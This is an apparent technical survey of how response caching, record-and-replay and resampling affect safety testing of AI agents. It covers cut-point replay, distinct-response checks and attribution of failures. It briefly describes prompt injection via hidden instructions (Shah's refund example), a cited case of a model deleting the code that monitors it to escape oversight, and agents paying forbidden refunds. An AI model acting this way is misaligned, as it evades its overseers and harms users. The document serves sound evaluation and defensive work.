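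The choice of summary statistic can also change a safety conclusion. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compares models with the scientific agents built on them, running the same 50 requests three times in each configuration. It reports both the average success rate and the share of requests that succeeded at least once in three attempts. In one comparison, both measures showed a large loss of safety, but the size of the loss differed. If every repeat had been served from a cache, all three attempts at each request would have had the same result, and the two measures would have been equal.

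Developers of the largest models also run agent safety tests. Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 5 cover malicious use of coding and computer-use agents, and resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. An attacker can plant the same instructions on many web pages or send them in many emails, so it is useful to know both whether an attack succeeds on one attempt and whether it succeeds within many. Measuring the second requires fresh runs.

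### Counting distinct responses

A tester can check whether repeated attempts differed. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) reported that the hundred attempts per behaviour in one of its own experiments had in effect been one attempt repeated, although the model had generated every response afresh. The paper proposes a check, one line of code long, that divides the number of distinct responses for each behaviour by the number of attempts, then takes the median over all behaviours.

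The ratio of distinct responses to total responses is 1 if all 100 responses differ, and 0.01 if a response cache supplies 99 copies of the first. It ranged from 0.97 to 1.00 in Zhang and colleagues' final published results. Researchers can calculate it from the saved responses alone, even when the testing tool doesn't label cache hits. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, likewise asks researchers to report some control for uniqueness or diversity alongside success within many attempts. It also asks them to choose the number of attempts in advance and state whether they stop after the first success, since stopping early leaves fewer responses to count.

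A low ratio can have a legitimate cause. Many systems have a filter that blocks suspicious requests before they reach the model and returns a fixed refusal. If the filter blocks 93 of 100 attempts, at most 8 distinct responses remain and the ratio is no higher than 0.08, even though the system handled every attempt afresh. The filter is working as intended, and customers would see the same refusal. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend that a low ratio trigger a warning rather than invalidate the test.

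To resolve the warning, a tester can set aside the fixed refusals and compute the ratio for the model's own answers alone. The tester should also check the log to confirm that the filter ran on each attempt, because a cache can store a filter's refusal and return it later. If the filter is deterministic and reads only the request, it will block the same request every time, in the test and in deployment. In that case, a hundred real blocks provide no more information than one, and caching the refusal loses no information.

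The check needs some adjustment for agents:

- **Short outputs repeat naturally.** If the support agent's output is only the name of one of four tools, 100 fresh runs contain at most four distinct responses. A small batch with the cache off shows what ratio to expect.
- **Trivial differences inflate the count.** Random IDs and timestamps can make copied answers look distinct, so the tester should remove them first.
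- **Shared openings need a separate count for each step.** If a cache supplies the first two steps and the rest run live, the full trajectories may all differ while the ratio at step one is 0.01.
- **Separate evaluations need a joint count.** If Tuesday's 50 answers replay Monday's, each day has a ratio of 1 but the two together have a ratio of 0.5.

A high ratio doesn't prove that the attempts were independent in any useful sense. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 produced at least two different texts for 82% of Larsen's requests, but its label changed on only 9%. Most of the new texts expressed the same decision in different words. Testers can use the ratio to detect copying, but they still have to count outcomes to learn about risk.

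### More prompts or more repeats

A red team can spend its budget on more prompts, to find where an agent fails, or on more fresh runs of each prompt, to see the range of things the agent does in response. Caching saves money by cutting out the repeated fresh runs, so whether it is worthwhile depends on what the tester wants to find.

Testers are usually more likely to find at least one failure by trying more prompts than by repeating the same ones. Suppose one prompt in ten has a 10% chance of failing on each run, the rest are safe, and the tester has 100 fresh runs. Running 100 different prompts once each finds at least one failure 63% of the time. Running ten prompts ten times each does so 49% of the time, and running one prompt 100 times does so only 10% of the time, because the repeats mostly go to safe prompts. As long as new prompts come from the same population and require no extra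 resources, spreading the runs across more prompts never lowers the chance of finding a failure.

New prompts for agents usually take work to prepare, however. Someone may have to build a test database, write the attack and check that the grader recognises the harmful action. If preparing each prompt uses as much of the budget as 20 runs, the same budget covers either three prompts with 13 runs each, which find a failure 21% of the time, or four prompts with five runs each, which find one 15% of the time. Some repetition is worthwhile in that case. The added prompts must also differ in substance, because a second wording of the same request may carry nearly the same risk as the first.

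It makes sense to spend the money saved by a cache on new prompts when the tester wants an average rate or a wide search, or when the deployed agent's behavior hardly varies between runs. It also makes sense after a change to the agent's own code, when stored answers are enough to test the old prompts. But new prompts, however many, can't replace repeated fresh runs of the prompt that matters when one known action would be disastrous, when attackers can retry freely, or when the developer wants to confirm that a fix has removed a rare failure.

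Testers can also split the budget into two stages, first running every prompt a few times and then spending the remaining money on those with mixed outcomes. In Larsen's experiment, about 73% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B received the same label in all 20 answers, so most repeats changed nothing. However, the two-stage approach would miss rare failures on prompts that passed every time in the first stage. Five clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%, so some second-stage runs should go to a random selection of prompts with unanimous results, and to any prompt whose failure would be especially harmful.

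### The experiment that would measure the cache itself

These studies measure how much fresh answers vary, but none compares results with and without a response cache, so the cache's effect has to be inferred. This is straightforward for single-message tests with a full cache. Someone with the raw answers from an experiment like Nguyen and colleagues' could pick one of the 100 answers to each request at random, replace the other 99 with copies of it and recompute the results. Repeating the draw many times would show how often the model would pass a cached test.

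Agents need a live experiment, because how often the cache matches depends on what the tools return. A researcher could take one agent, 100 attack prompts and 50 attempts per prompt, and compare four conditions:

1. no response cache
2. an exact-match cache without a repeat number in its key
3. the same cache with a repeat number
4. a semantic cache

Every condition would use the same model version, temperature and tools, and the researcher would reset the test database before each attempt. The researcher would also interleave the conditions over the same days, so that an update to a hosted model affected all of them equally. Reworded attacks would show whether the semantic cache returns old refusals for new wordings.

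The cached conditions need many refills because a single filled cache gives only one sample of the possible results, which could make caching look harmless by chance. Emptying and refilling the second condition's cache 30 times would show how much the results vary. If the cache matched at every step, this would take only 3,000 fresh trajectories, since the remaining attempts would be copies. The judge should grade each distinct trajectory once, without knowing which condition it came from, and reuse that verdict for exact copies.

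The main results would be the average failure rate, success within 50 attempts, the share of model calls served from the cache and the ratio of distinct responses at each step. If the tools return the same results every time, probability theory predicts that the second condition will leave the average failure rate unchanged over many cache refills and lower success within 50 attempts towards that average. The third condition should match the first on its initial run and reproduce its own results on the next. Theory can't predict how quickly changes in an ordinary agent's tool results will stop its requests from matching cached ones, and so how much of this distortion will remain in practice.

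## Experiments with recorded runs as regression tests

Developers can record one run and replay the model's answers after every change to their code. Many regression tests work better this way than with fresh answers, because any new failure must then come from the developer's own code. Red-team tests still need fresh answers from the model.

Docker's cagent, now called Docker Agent, turns a recording into a test in a few steps. Docker's example is an agent that reviews a source file for security problems.

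1. The developer runs the agent once with the `--record` option, which saves the model's responses to a file called a cassette.
2. The developer stores the cassette alongside the project's test code.
3. After every code change, the build server runs the agent with the `--fake` option, and cagent answers each model request from the cassette. The server needs no API key.
4. When the agent's instructions change significantly, the developer deletes the cassette and records a new one.

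The cassette holds only traffic with the model's provider, so the agent's own tools presumably still run during replay. According to Docker's current command reference, `--record` also generates an end-to-end test from the recorded session.

### What a replayed test can detect

Suppose a developer rewrites the support agent's parser, and the new version loses the decimal point, so a refund of $20.00 becomes $2,000. A replayed test feeds the recorded model output through the new parser, and a check on the refund amount fails.

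A test that replays recorded responses can't detect a change in the model. Red Hat describes an agent that passes all its unit tests after an update, then starts searching the web whenever a customer says "Hello". The tests replace the model with canned responses, so they cover only the surrounding code for retries, parsing and prompt assembly. Recordings have the same limit because a replay in which the model originally called no tool will never show a tool call, even if the current model would make one.

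Changes to the agent's instructions are harder to classify, because developers store them with the code but only the model can respond to them. Docker suggests recording one session with an expensive model and running 100 versions of the agent's configuration against the recording. If cagent compares the instructions when it matches requests, versions with new instructions won't match the recording. If it ignores them, all 100 versions receive answers that the model wrote for the original instructions. Neither result shows how the model would respond to the new wording. The method suits settings that never reach the model, such as which tool calls need a person's approval.

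### Running part of a recorded incident live

In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) tested how well recorded incidents work as regression tests. With their tool, also called Chronicle, a developer marks each point where a rerun could turn out differently: a model call, a tool call or a decision about the next step. Chawla and Koul call these points boundaries. Each time the agent crosses one, the tool saves the input, the output and details such as the model version.

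Chronicle numbers the crossings of each boundary separately. An agent that calls the model, places an order and calls the model again produces `agent[1]`, `place_order[1]` and `agent[2]`. In a later test, the developer chooses which crossings return their recorded output and which run the current code. Chawla and Koul call this cut-point replay, and it is a form of partial replay.

The experiments use six small constructed incidents, each with a model call, a tool call and a second model call. In each one, a tool without a safety check does something harmful, and a fixed version of the tool adds the check.

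| Incident | What the faulty tool does | Check in the fixed tool |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | Pays an amount taken from the order number | Maximum refund |
| Invoice | Sends the wrong currency | Currency check |
| Trade | Treats a dollar amount as a number of shares | Maximum order value |
| Email | Writes to too many people | List of permitted recipients |
| Payout | Pays into a substituted account | Account check |
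| Deletion | Removes a production file | Block on deletion |

In the trade incident, the request is for about $1,000 of stock, or about five shares, but the agent sells 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The regression test passes only if the new check blocks the order.

In the first version of the test, every crossing returns its recorded output. The model's first answer orders 1,000 shares, the order tool returns the completed sale from the recording, and the test fails. The developer adds the maximum order value and runs the test again, but the tool's code never runs, so the tool returns the same recorded sale and the test still fails. It also fails after a harmless edit to the fixed code. On all six incidents, this kind of test failed on the faulty code, the fix and the harmless edit.

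When the order tool runs live instead, the model's first answer still comes from the recording, so the tool receives the same order for 1,000 shares. The test fails with the faulty tool, which sells the shares, and passes with the fixed tool, which rejects the order. It also passes after the harmless edit. This version of the test gave the right result for all six incidents.

Full replay failed here because the check is inside the tool, and full replay skips the code inside recorded steps. If the developer had put the same check in the code between the model and the tool, full replay would have run it and shown that it blocked the order. A team that relies on full replay therefore has to know which of its safety checks are inside recorded steps.

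### The 192 altered tools

Chawla and Koul also measured how many new faults the tests would catch. Software produced 192 altered versions of the six fixed tools by making small changes, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to" or altering a constant. A test detected an altered version if it gave a different result on that version than on the correct fix.

When every crossing was replayed from the recording, the test detected none of the 192 changed versions, because it never ran the changed code. When the tool ran live, the test detected 51. No test built from these recordings could have detected 110 of the other 141, because the change either affected code that the recorded input never reached or left the decision on that input unchanged. The remaining 31 still blocked the action and changed only parts of the output that the test deliberately ignored, such as a status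 label.

The test detected 51 of the 82 versions that behaved differently on the recorded input, or 62%. None of the versions it missed let the recorded harmful action through.

The 110 undetectable versions show how little of a safety check one incident covers. Suppose the maximum order value is $10,000 and a later edit accidentally raises it to $150,000. The tool still blocks the recorded $190,000 order, so the test passes, but a mistaken order for $100,000 would now go through. The developer can easily fill this gap with hand-written orders just above and below the limit, which need no model.

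Every model call in the benchmark went to a simple function that always returned the same answer. Chawla and Koul replayed the full recordings 20 times and found no differences, which shows that the storage and lookup work but doesn't show how a real model would behave. The tests that ran the tool live also ran the second model call live, so the simulation matters even more for them. With a real model, six of the suite's 12 model calls would cost money on every code change, and their answers could vary. Chronicle's figure of 3.6 milliseconds for the whole suite also depends on the simulation.

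A developer could avoid those calls by taking the second answer from the recording too. The tool would then refuse the order, but the agent would still give the customer the recorded reply for a completed sale. This works if the test checks only the tool, but not if it also needs to check what the agent tells the customer.

Chawla and Koul point out that they wrote the incidents, the fixes and the tests together, so the perfect score on the six incidents confirms that the method works as designed but doesn't estimate how many faults it would find elsewhere. The same caution applies to *AgentTrustCI* (Gupta, 2026), whose checks on recorded trajectories correctly classified all 30 planted faults and all 25 fault-free cases. Gupta describes this result as coverage of the authored test suite, not accuracy in production.

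### Perfect fidelity to one run

Another tool, agrepl, records at the network level. It places a proxy between the agent and the internet, saves every exchange, and replays the run with outside access blocked. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) reports a replay fidelity of 1.0, the maximum, over 250 replays of five workloads. Replay also cut the median time per step by 98.3%.

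The result is good evidence that agrepl returns what it saved. agrepl describes replay as "a lookup, not a re-execution", and a lookup should succeed every time. If the 250 replays were independent, the bound from the section on probability would put the rate of faulty replays below about 1.2%. This bound applies to the recorder's errors, not to the agent's own failure rate.

Replaying one recording 250 times gives a developer evidence about only a single run of the agent, just as repeated passes from a cache do. The replays match the recording perfectly whether the agent refused a forbidden refund or paid it in that run.

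*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a system that rebuilds an agent's state from a log of events. Two runs of its demonstration produce identical logs of 671 events, including 103 model calls, because every model and tool response comes from a saved file. Nakajima attributes this determinism to replaying an existing log and does not claim that running the agent is reproducible. *NovaFabric* (2026) likewise states that, in its replay modes, only substituting stored model responses makes a run deterministic.

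The two recording methods also miss different steps. In a talk published by AI Engineer, Chronicle's developers argue against recording at the network level because much of an agent's work, such as searching local files or reading its memory, doesn't use the network. Chronicle can record those steps, but only if the agent's developer marks them. An unmarked call runs live during replay, and Chronicle's checks don't cover it.

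### When a request no longer matches

Eventually a developer changes something that alters a request, and the recording contains no response to the new request. The replay tool can then stop with an error or send the request to the live model.

By default, Bernstein, a tool that coordinates agents, ends a replayed run if a request doesn't match the recording, with an error that includes instructions for recording again. According to Bernstein's *Deterministic LLM replay (hermetic by default)*, the key used for matching combines the model, prompt, provider, temperature and maximum answer length. An earlier key covered only the model and prompt, so a test at temperature zero could have received an answer recorded at 0.7.

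Bernstein also handles repeated requests better than an ordinary response cache. If an agent asked the same question twice and got answers A and B, the replay returns A and then B. A third request stops the run, because the recording has no third answer. A majority vote or a retry therefore gets the same sequence of answers as in the original run, without the copied votes described in the section on testing tools.

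Developers can switch Bernstein to a permissive mode, in which it logs a warning for each missing answer and calls the live model. When ActiveGraph loads a run, by default it reuses stored answers for requests that match and gets new answers from the live model for edited prompts. Its strict mode reruns the agent's code, compares every event with the original log and stops at the first difference. This also exposes code that depends on something outside the recording, such as the current time.

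Permissive replay can unintentionally combine parts of different runs into one that never happened. Suppose a developer recorded the support agent in May and edits the wording of its escalation step in November. The first two requests, in which the agent processes the complaint and the refund policy, still match the recording, so the replay returns the May model's responses. The third request contains the new wording, so the current model handles it and the rest of the run. If the provider has updated the model since May, the run contains responses from two different models.

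A pass comes from replaying one recorded opening and running the ending live once, though the developer may take it as evidence about the new wording. Repeating the test can't reveal mistakes that the agent sometimes makes in the opening steps but didn't make in the recording, a weakness described in the section on probability.

Partial replay is sound when the developer chooses and reports the point where the run switches from recorded to live responses. ActiveGraph has a separate feature for this, which copies a run up to a chosen event and continues live from there. In permissive mode, the switch happens at the first mismatch, which can move with every edit. Bernstein reports the number of matched and unmatched requests for each replay, so a developer can at least see whether a run mixed recorded and live responses.

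The permissive approach, which records any missing answer from the live model, is convenient while a developer is still building a test. Warlock.js' *Record / replay testing* describes a reasonable compromise in which this is the default, but developers should use a strict mode on the build server, where a missing answer fails the build.

Strictness helps only if the tool compares the right things. Chronicle looks up a recorded output by the boundary's name and number, and stops if the count of crossings changes. If a new version of the support agent looks up order B before order A instead of after it, the count stays the same, so Chronicle doesn't stop and each lookup returns the other order's details. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) recommends matching tool calls by their arguments and the simulated state of the system, so that a harmless change in sequence doesn't produce wrong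 data.

### The case for holding the model fixed

Recorded answers remove the false alarms that would make a large test suite almost useless for checking routine code changes. If a suite has 200 tests and each passes 98% of the time with live model calls, all 200 pass in less than 2% of runs. Nearly every code change would appear to break something, and developers would soon learn to rerun failed tests until they passed.

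Stored answers also let developers test safety checks against rare behaviour. The support agent orders a forbidden refund in one run out of 50, so it would take about 50 live runs, on average, to test the check that should block it once. A recorded or invented refund order tests the check every time. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) makes this argument for replacing the model with a stand-in, because getting a live model to call a particular tool can take a lot of trial and error, while a stand-in does it at once.

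Airbnb instead uses stored answers to measure small improvements. Its engineers use a judge model to score the outputs of competing versions of a system. Saberidokht reports in *From weeks to a day* that the same judge's scores drift by about 1% between runs on the same data, while the real differences between versions are often only 1% to 3%. Regenerating the reference answers adds more noise, because about three-quarters of them change even when the model gets identical inputs.

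More than half of the outputs from competing versions were identical text, so Airbnb now stores the reference answers and the judge's scores. It looks up each score by the test item, the model's output, the judge's configuration and the metric. When two versions give the same answer to a question, they get the same score, and the question no longer adds noise to the comparison.

Suppose two versions answer 1,000 questions and agree word for word on 600. If the judge scores every answer afresh, its random errors on all 1,000 questions affect the measured difference between the versions. Reusing stored scores for identical answers means that only errors on the other 400 affect it. If the judge's errors are independent and similar in size across questions, this reduces the random error in the comparison by just over a third.

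With this use of caching, a new version of the system under test still generates its own answers, and the judge scores any answer that isn't already cached. But the cache also preserves the judge's mistakes. Saberidokht describes an item whose scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.88 over five judgements, and a cache would keep whichever score came first. Saberidokht rejects majority voting because it selects the judge's most frequent verdict, which may be wrong, but a stored score has the same weakness. Judging a small sample repeatedly would show which items have unstable scores.

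Besides using stored results, Airbnb runs a small set of representative inputs, including cases from earlier incidents, through the whole production system before each release. These runs find faults that appear only when the parts work together, such as an early processing step that cuts off text the model needed.

### A split test suite

Replayed tests and live tests check different things, so a team can run them on different schedules. Red Hat recommends running tests with a stand-in model on every proposed code change and live tests every night. Song adds a useful intermediate kind of test, in which the real model makes the decisions but the tools return saved results.

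| Kind of test | Model | Tools | When to run it | What it finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed | Recorded answers | Recorded, or current code in a sandbox | Every code change | Faults in the code around the model |
| Live model, saved tool results | Several fresh runs | Saved results, matched by arguments | Changes to instructions or tool descriptions | Changes in the model's decisions |
| Fully live | Many fresh runs | A test environment, reset each time | Nightly, and after any model change | Failure rates, and faults where parts meet |

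The middle layer needs an explicit rule for tool calls that have no saved result. ZenML's *Replay a failure and fork it* describes a tool, Kitaru, that reruns the model and the agent's code on a recorded case. By default, the agent's tool calls go to the live services, so replaying a refund pays the customer again. Developers can set Kitaru to use the recorded results instead and to stop if the agent makes a call that isn't in the recording. A stop may mean that the model has chosen a new path, which is often what the developer wanted to find out.

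For the live layers, the number of runs matters as much as the schedule. Red Hat runs each query eight times by default and, in its example, requires an 85% success rate, so seven of the eight runs must pass. That threshold suits ordinary tool choices but not actions that should never happen, because the agent could pay a forbidden refund in one of the eight runs and still pass the test. Song runs each safety case three to five times and requires every run to pass. A single failure therefore fails the test, but five runs have only about a 10% chance of showing a failure that occurs in 2% of runs.

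Nightly tests can make up for small samples if someone combines the results. Eight runs a night add up to 240 in a month, enough for a 99% chance of seeing at least one instance of a failure that occurs in 2% of runs, provided that the agent and model stay the same. A team that checks only whether each night's test met its threshold could miss that evidence.

Live tests also raise false alarms. Docker Agent has an evaluation command that sends recorded questions to the live agent and compares the results with an earlier run. According to Docker's *Evaluation*, any test that passed before and fails now blocks the change, regardless of the tolerance the developer has set for average scores. If 50 tests each pass 98% of the time and each is run once, chance alone would block about 63% of unchanged agents. Docker's `--repeat` option helps identify these false alarms by labeling tests with mixed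 results as flaky.

A change of model should trigger the live tests even if the team's own code hasn't changed. Song treats a provider's forced move to a new model as a release in its own right, with fresh verification. The replayed suite won't detect the change, because it will keep passing on the old model's answers. The team should run the live tests before making new recordings for the replayed suite. Otherwise, a developer may record the new model's behaviour, good or bad, as the expected result.

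Recordings of incidents are an exception because they preserve a dangerous answer that the model once gave. A new recording would probably contain a harmless answer, which would not test the safety check. The team should keep the old answer for testing the check, updating its format if the tool's interface changes, and use fresh runs to measure how often the current model still gives that answer.

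## Experiments in reproducing and explaining recorded failures

Someone investigating a failed run usually wants to know what happened, why it happened and how likely it was. Suppose the support agent has paid a forbidden refund. Full replay shows what happened, because the investigator can stop it at any step and see what text the model had received. The other two questions require resampling. The investigator has to change a suspected cause to see whether the model still orders the refund, and query the model many more times to estimate how likely the refund was.

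Different causes of a failure call for different remedies. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* points out that developers looking at a single failure may be unable to tell a real defect from an unlucky sample or a temporary condition in the environment. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a model that deletes the code that monitors it. If the model was confused, perhaps because it was trying to make the program faster, a simple filter that holds destructive actions for a user's approval may be enough. If it was deliberately escaping oversight, it would find a way around the filter. *Model Incrimination* argues that a worrying action doesn't prove malign intent, and its protocol begins by listing the possible explanations.

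### Rerunning 536 failures

In August 2026, *Repair or Resample?* reported how often recorded failures happen again. The researchers ran 200 web tasks on each of three multi-agent frameworks, AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One. Every run used the model DeepSeek V4 Flash at temperature zero. Of the 600 runs, 536 failed. Human annotators read each failed run and marked the earliest step that showed the mistake.

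The researchers then tried to reproduce each failure three times by full rerun and three times by partial replay. A full rerun started the task again with every call live. A partial replay used their tool SymTrace to return the recorded answers before the marked step, then ran that step and everything after it live. A judge model counted the failure as reproduced only if the new run made the same kind of mistake, for the same reason, at a corresponding point.

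Full reruns reproduced the failure 68% of the time, and partial replays did so 81% of the time. Full reruns reproduced 41% of failures in all three attempts, and partial replays reproduced 52%. If every failure had the same 68% chance of recurring in a full rerun, only about 31% would have recurred in all three, so some failures must recur much more reliably than others.

Up to three full reruns solved only 6.9% of the failed tasks, so when a rerun didn't reproduce the original failure, the agent usually failed in a new way. An investigator who reruns an incident and sees another failure could easily end up studying a different problem.

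Successful runs were even less repeatable. The researchers reran 54 of them three times each under the same settings. Of the 162 reruns, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. Setting the temperature to zero didn't prevent this variation. The high failure rate is partly a selection effect, because many runs that succeed once on hard tasks do so by luck.

### Why exact early steps led to different endings

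In SymTrace's partial replays, all 6,159 replayed early steps matched the originals, but about one attempt in five didn't end in the original failure.

For 71% of the failures, the marked step came so early that SymTrace replayed only two or three steps before switching to live execution. In those cases, partial replay reproduced the failure about 10 percentage points more often than a full rerun. The difference was 18 points when SymTrace replayed four to eight steps and 26 points when it replayed nine or more.

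The marked step also ran live, so the model could answer differently. In one task, three attempts began with identical steps and then gave three different answers, none backed by evidence. In another, Wikipedia's service had returned data during the original run but rejected the replay's requests as too frequent. Recording the marked step too would have removed this variation, but the failure would then have recurred only because SymTrace returned it from storage.

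The judge's errors account for a small part of the gap. The researchers checked 72 of its verdicts and found five clear errors, all of them cases where the judge had missed a reproduction. They estimate that between 3% and 7% of all verdicts were wrong.

Replay also causes problems when the agent has changed outside systems, because it returns the recorded results without repeating the changes. Suppose the support agent's recording includes a completed refund and the next step runs live against a fresh test database. The agent checks the account, finds no refund and may pay it again. The second payment would result from the replay rather than from anything the agent did in the incident. To avoid this, an investigator has to restore the database as well as the conversation, or safely repeat the write before live execution begins.

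### When a rerun succeeds after a fix

Developers often test a fix by running the failed task again. If the new run succeeds, the fix may have worked, or the model may just have made a better choice this time.

*Repair or Resample?* compared plain reruns with two common repair methods, each with up to three attempts. One method showed the agents their failed answer and asked them to reflect on it, and the other added critical feedback. Reflection solved 4.3% of the failed tasks and critical feedback solved 3.7%, while plain reruns solved 6.9%. The differences are small enough to be chance, but they give no sign that the advice helped. A developer who tried only reflection would have counted 23 repaired failures and might have credited all of them to that method.

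In one of these cases, the task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. The agents failed because the web pages they read didn't contain the weather records. In a plain rerun, they still didn't find the records, but answered 30% and said that they were relying on general historical patterns. The automatic grader accepted this answer and recorded the failure as repaired.

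To tell a fix from luck, a developer needs to know how often the agent would have recovered anyway. Canale and Soulis (2026) measure this in *ReplayRCA*, using agents that work in the simulated back office of an online shop. After a failed run, a second model reads the record, picks a step and proposes one replacement action. The software restores the state before that step, takes the replacement action and lets the original agent continue five times. As a placebo, it then does the same with the agent's original action. The difference between the two success rates is the effect of the replacement.

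Canale and Soulis selected failures that usually recurred, but when the software replayed the original action at randomly chosen steps as a placebo, 27.7% of the continuations still succeeded. At the steps chosen by the best diagnosing model, the placebo succeeded less than 5% of the time. The diagnosing models tended to choose late steps, which leave the agent fewer decisions to redo. For a fair comparison, the placebo therefore has to restart from the same step as the fix.

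If the chance of recovery is 27.7%, a useless fix would pass a single test more than one time in four but would pass five in a row only about once in 600 tries.

In one item, a plausible fix did worse than no fix. The agent had paid a customer's compensation but had sent an incomplete email. Nine of the 13 diagnosing models rewrote the email at step 43. All five continuations passed for seven of these models and four of five passed for the other two, compared with one of five for the placebo. Another model changed the amount of the last refund, one step earlier. None of its five continuations passed, compared with three of five for the placebo, which kept the original refund. With so few runs, this is weak evidence that changing the refund did harm. If the change had made no difference, all three passes would still have been in the placebo group one time in 12.

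### How to tell whether a replay is faithful

All of these methods depend on restoring the original run correctly, and whether a replay counts as faithful depends on what the investigator compares. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (November 2026) audited replays of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, where agents act by writing code that calls simulated phone, payment, music and other apps. The replays executed the saved code again without running a model, so any difference from the original run had to come from the simulated apps or the software around them.

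AppWorld uses random numbers for things such as login tokens, the strings that prove a user has logged in. Liu and Lu tried two ways of controlling these numbers. The first set the random seed once, at the start of the run, and the second reset it to the same value before every recorded interaction. They replayed each run twice with each method and accepted it only if both replays matched the original.

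| What had to match | Accepted with the seed set once | Accepted with the seed reset before each interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Printed text, database changes and verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Under the strictest comparison, the choice of method changed the result for 26 runs. When Liu and Lu ignored the printed text, that number fell to four. Most of the rejected replays had printed a login token with a different expiry time. Liu and Lu tried to run 25 of these to the end, and 24 finished with the right database changes and verdict. The other ran out of time, and its final state is unknown.

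A replay can therefore reach the right state even if its printed text doesn't match the original. The mismatch still matters if a model continues from that point, because the model would read the changed text and might act on it.

The strict rule also rejected some kinds of run far more often than others. With the seed set once, it accepted all 41 runs with at most one login but only 1 of the 30 runs with more than one. An investigator who used that setting and discarded every mismatch would study almost only short, simple failures.

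The remaining four cases were real differences. The phone app's database held different rows, including different password-reset codes, but the automatic grader gave the same verdict because its tests didn't depend on those rows. When Liu and Lu saved the database changes after the grader ran instead of before, the number of runs accepted under the strict rule fell from 68 to 58, because the grader had redirected the export to a different copy of the data.

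### A matching replay with different random state

One run, with 65 interactions and 20 logins, passed every check under both methods. The printed text, database changes and verdict all matched the original, and the two replays' final database tables matched each other. However, the random number generator had reached a different position in its sequence in each replay, which none of these checks covered.

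Liu and Lu exposed the difference by adding one more call at the end of each replay:

1. The call asked the music app to send a password-reset code, with the same email address in both replays.
2. Both replays reported success and printed the same response.
3. The databases no longer matched, because the app had drawn a different reset code in each replay.
4. When Liu and Lu repeated the test but set both generators to the same seed just before the call, the databases matched.

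They ran each version twice, and each gave the same result both times. Either code would have worked for the user, so the difference did no harm here, but it shows that two replays can match on everything an investigator has checked and still diverge at the next step.

A second test on the same run had a more serious outcome. The 20 logins had produced 20 different tokens when the seed was set once, but only one token when it was reset each time. Liu and Lu added a short program that logged out with the latest token and then tried to use the first one. In the replay with different tokens, the first token still worked, and the program could read and change the user's playlists. In the other replay, logging out had cancelled the only token, so the app refused both the read and the change. An investigator asking whether an old login still worked after a logout would get opposite answers from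 two replays that had passed the same checks.

A stricter method could have caught this, because the two replays had already sent different tokens in their earlier requests. SymTrace compares the full content of each request and stops at the first mismatch. The audit doesn't show how common the problem is. Liu and Lu studied one old version of AppWorld and one set of agent runs, and a smaller check of 12 cases in another test environment found no discrepancies.

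*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* shows that replays can agree with each other and still differ from the live run. The researchers saved the state of a simulated task at 24 points and restored five copies from each. Tools in the environment failed at random, but the saved state omitted the position of the random number generator. The five copies agreed at every point because they all started from the same wrong position. They differed from the live run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. Saving the generator's position removed every difference.

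The final grades matched in every case, so comparing outcomes alone would have made the faulty restoration look perfect. The test used a fixed program instead of a model, and the program retried each tool until it worked. A model might have reacted to the extra failures. The researchers propose that anyone who explains a failure by replaying it should also report how often restored runs match the original when nothing was changed.

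### Finding the step that decided the outcome

Shah's *Causal Agent Replay*, published in June 2026, uses resampling to find the step that led to a failure. Its example is another support agent, which receives a customer message containing a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. The tool call moves the money, but the agent has already decided to issue the refund by then.

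Shah's software resamples each step in turn, lets the agent run to the end each time, and counts the bad outcomes. The counts are not straightforward to interpret, because every step after the resampled one is also new. Suppose the agent decides to issue a refund in 30% of runs and always follows through once it has decided.

| Resampled step | Runs that then end in a refund |
|---|---|
| Looking up the order | 30% |
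| Deciding to refund | 30% |
| Calling the refund tool | 100% |
| Writing the confirmation | 100% |

The lookup appears to matter as much as the decision, but resampling it helps only because the agent then has to decide again. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which resampling still makes a statistically clear difference. In this example, that step is the decision, the agent's last chance to avoid the refund.

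The rule works well when a single decision determines a run's outcome. It is less stable when the agent has a small chance of changing course later. If the agent would abandon the refund 2% of the time at the tool call, 20 resamples would probably miss that, and the rule would select the decision. Several hundred resamples would probably detect it, and the rule would select the tool call instead. Because the selected step can depend on the number of resamples, an investigator should also look at the size of each step's effect.

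Finding where the agent made a decision also doesn't show what prompted it. Shah's software can replace a tool result, edit the conversation or swap the model, and then continue the run. An investigator could remove the hidden instruction from the customer's message and see whether the refund rate falls. Anthropic applies the same idea in CHIVE, a system that looks for changes to a prompt that alter a model's behaviour. It first samples 30 responses to each prompt to get a range of behaviour to explain.

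### Why repeated estimates should not come from a cache

Some failures happen only when an agent makes two mistakes. For example, the support agent might pay a forbidden refund only if it misreads the policy and also skips a final check. Shah divides responsibility in such cases with the Shapley value, a game theory method for sharing credit among contributors.

The software holds some steps at their recorded actions and resamples the rest. The figures from a test with simulated steps are consistent with a run that fails only if two steps both go wrong, where each goes wrong 30% of the time when resampled. The run fails 9% of the time if the software resamples both steps, 30% of the time if it holds one at its recorded mistake, and every time if it holds both.

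Holding the misreading fixed first raises the failure rate by 21 points, from 9% to 30%, and then holding the skipped check fixed too adds 70 points. In the opposite order, the skipped check adds 21 points and the misreading adds 70. The Shapley value averages over both orders, so each step gets 45.5 points, and the two add up to the full rise of 91. Shah's software estimated 44 and 45 points for these steps, and nearly zero for a third step that had no effect. The simpler one-step method would assign 91 points to the earlier step and 70 to the later one, which together exceed the full rise.

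With more steps there are too many orders to try them all, so the software samples orders at random. The same combinations of held steps keep coming up, including the one with no steps held, which starts every order. Estimating each combination once and caching the result would save a lot of money, but Shah deliberately doesn't do this.

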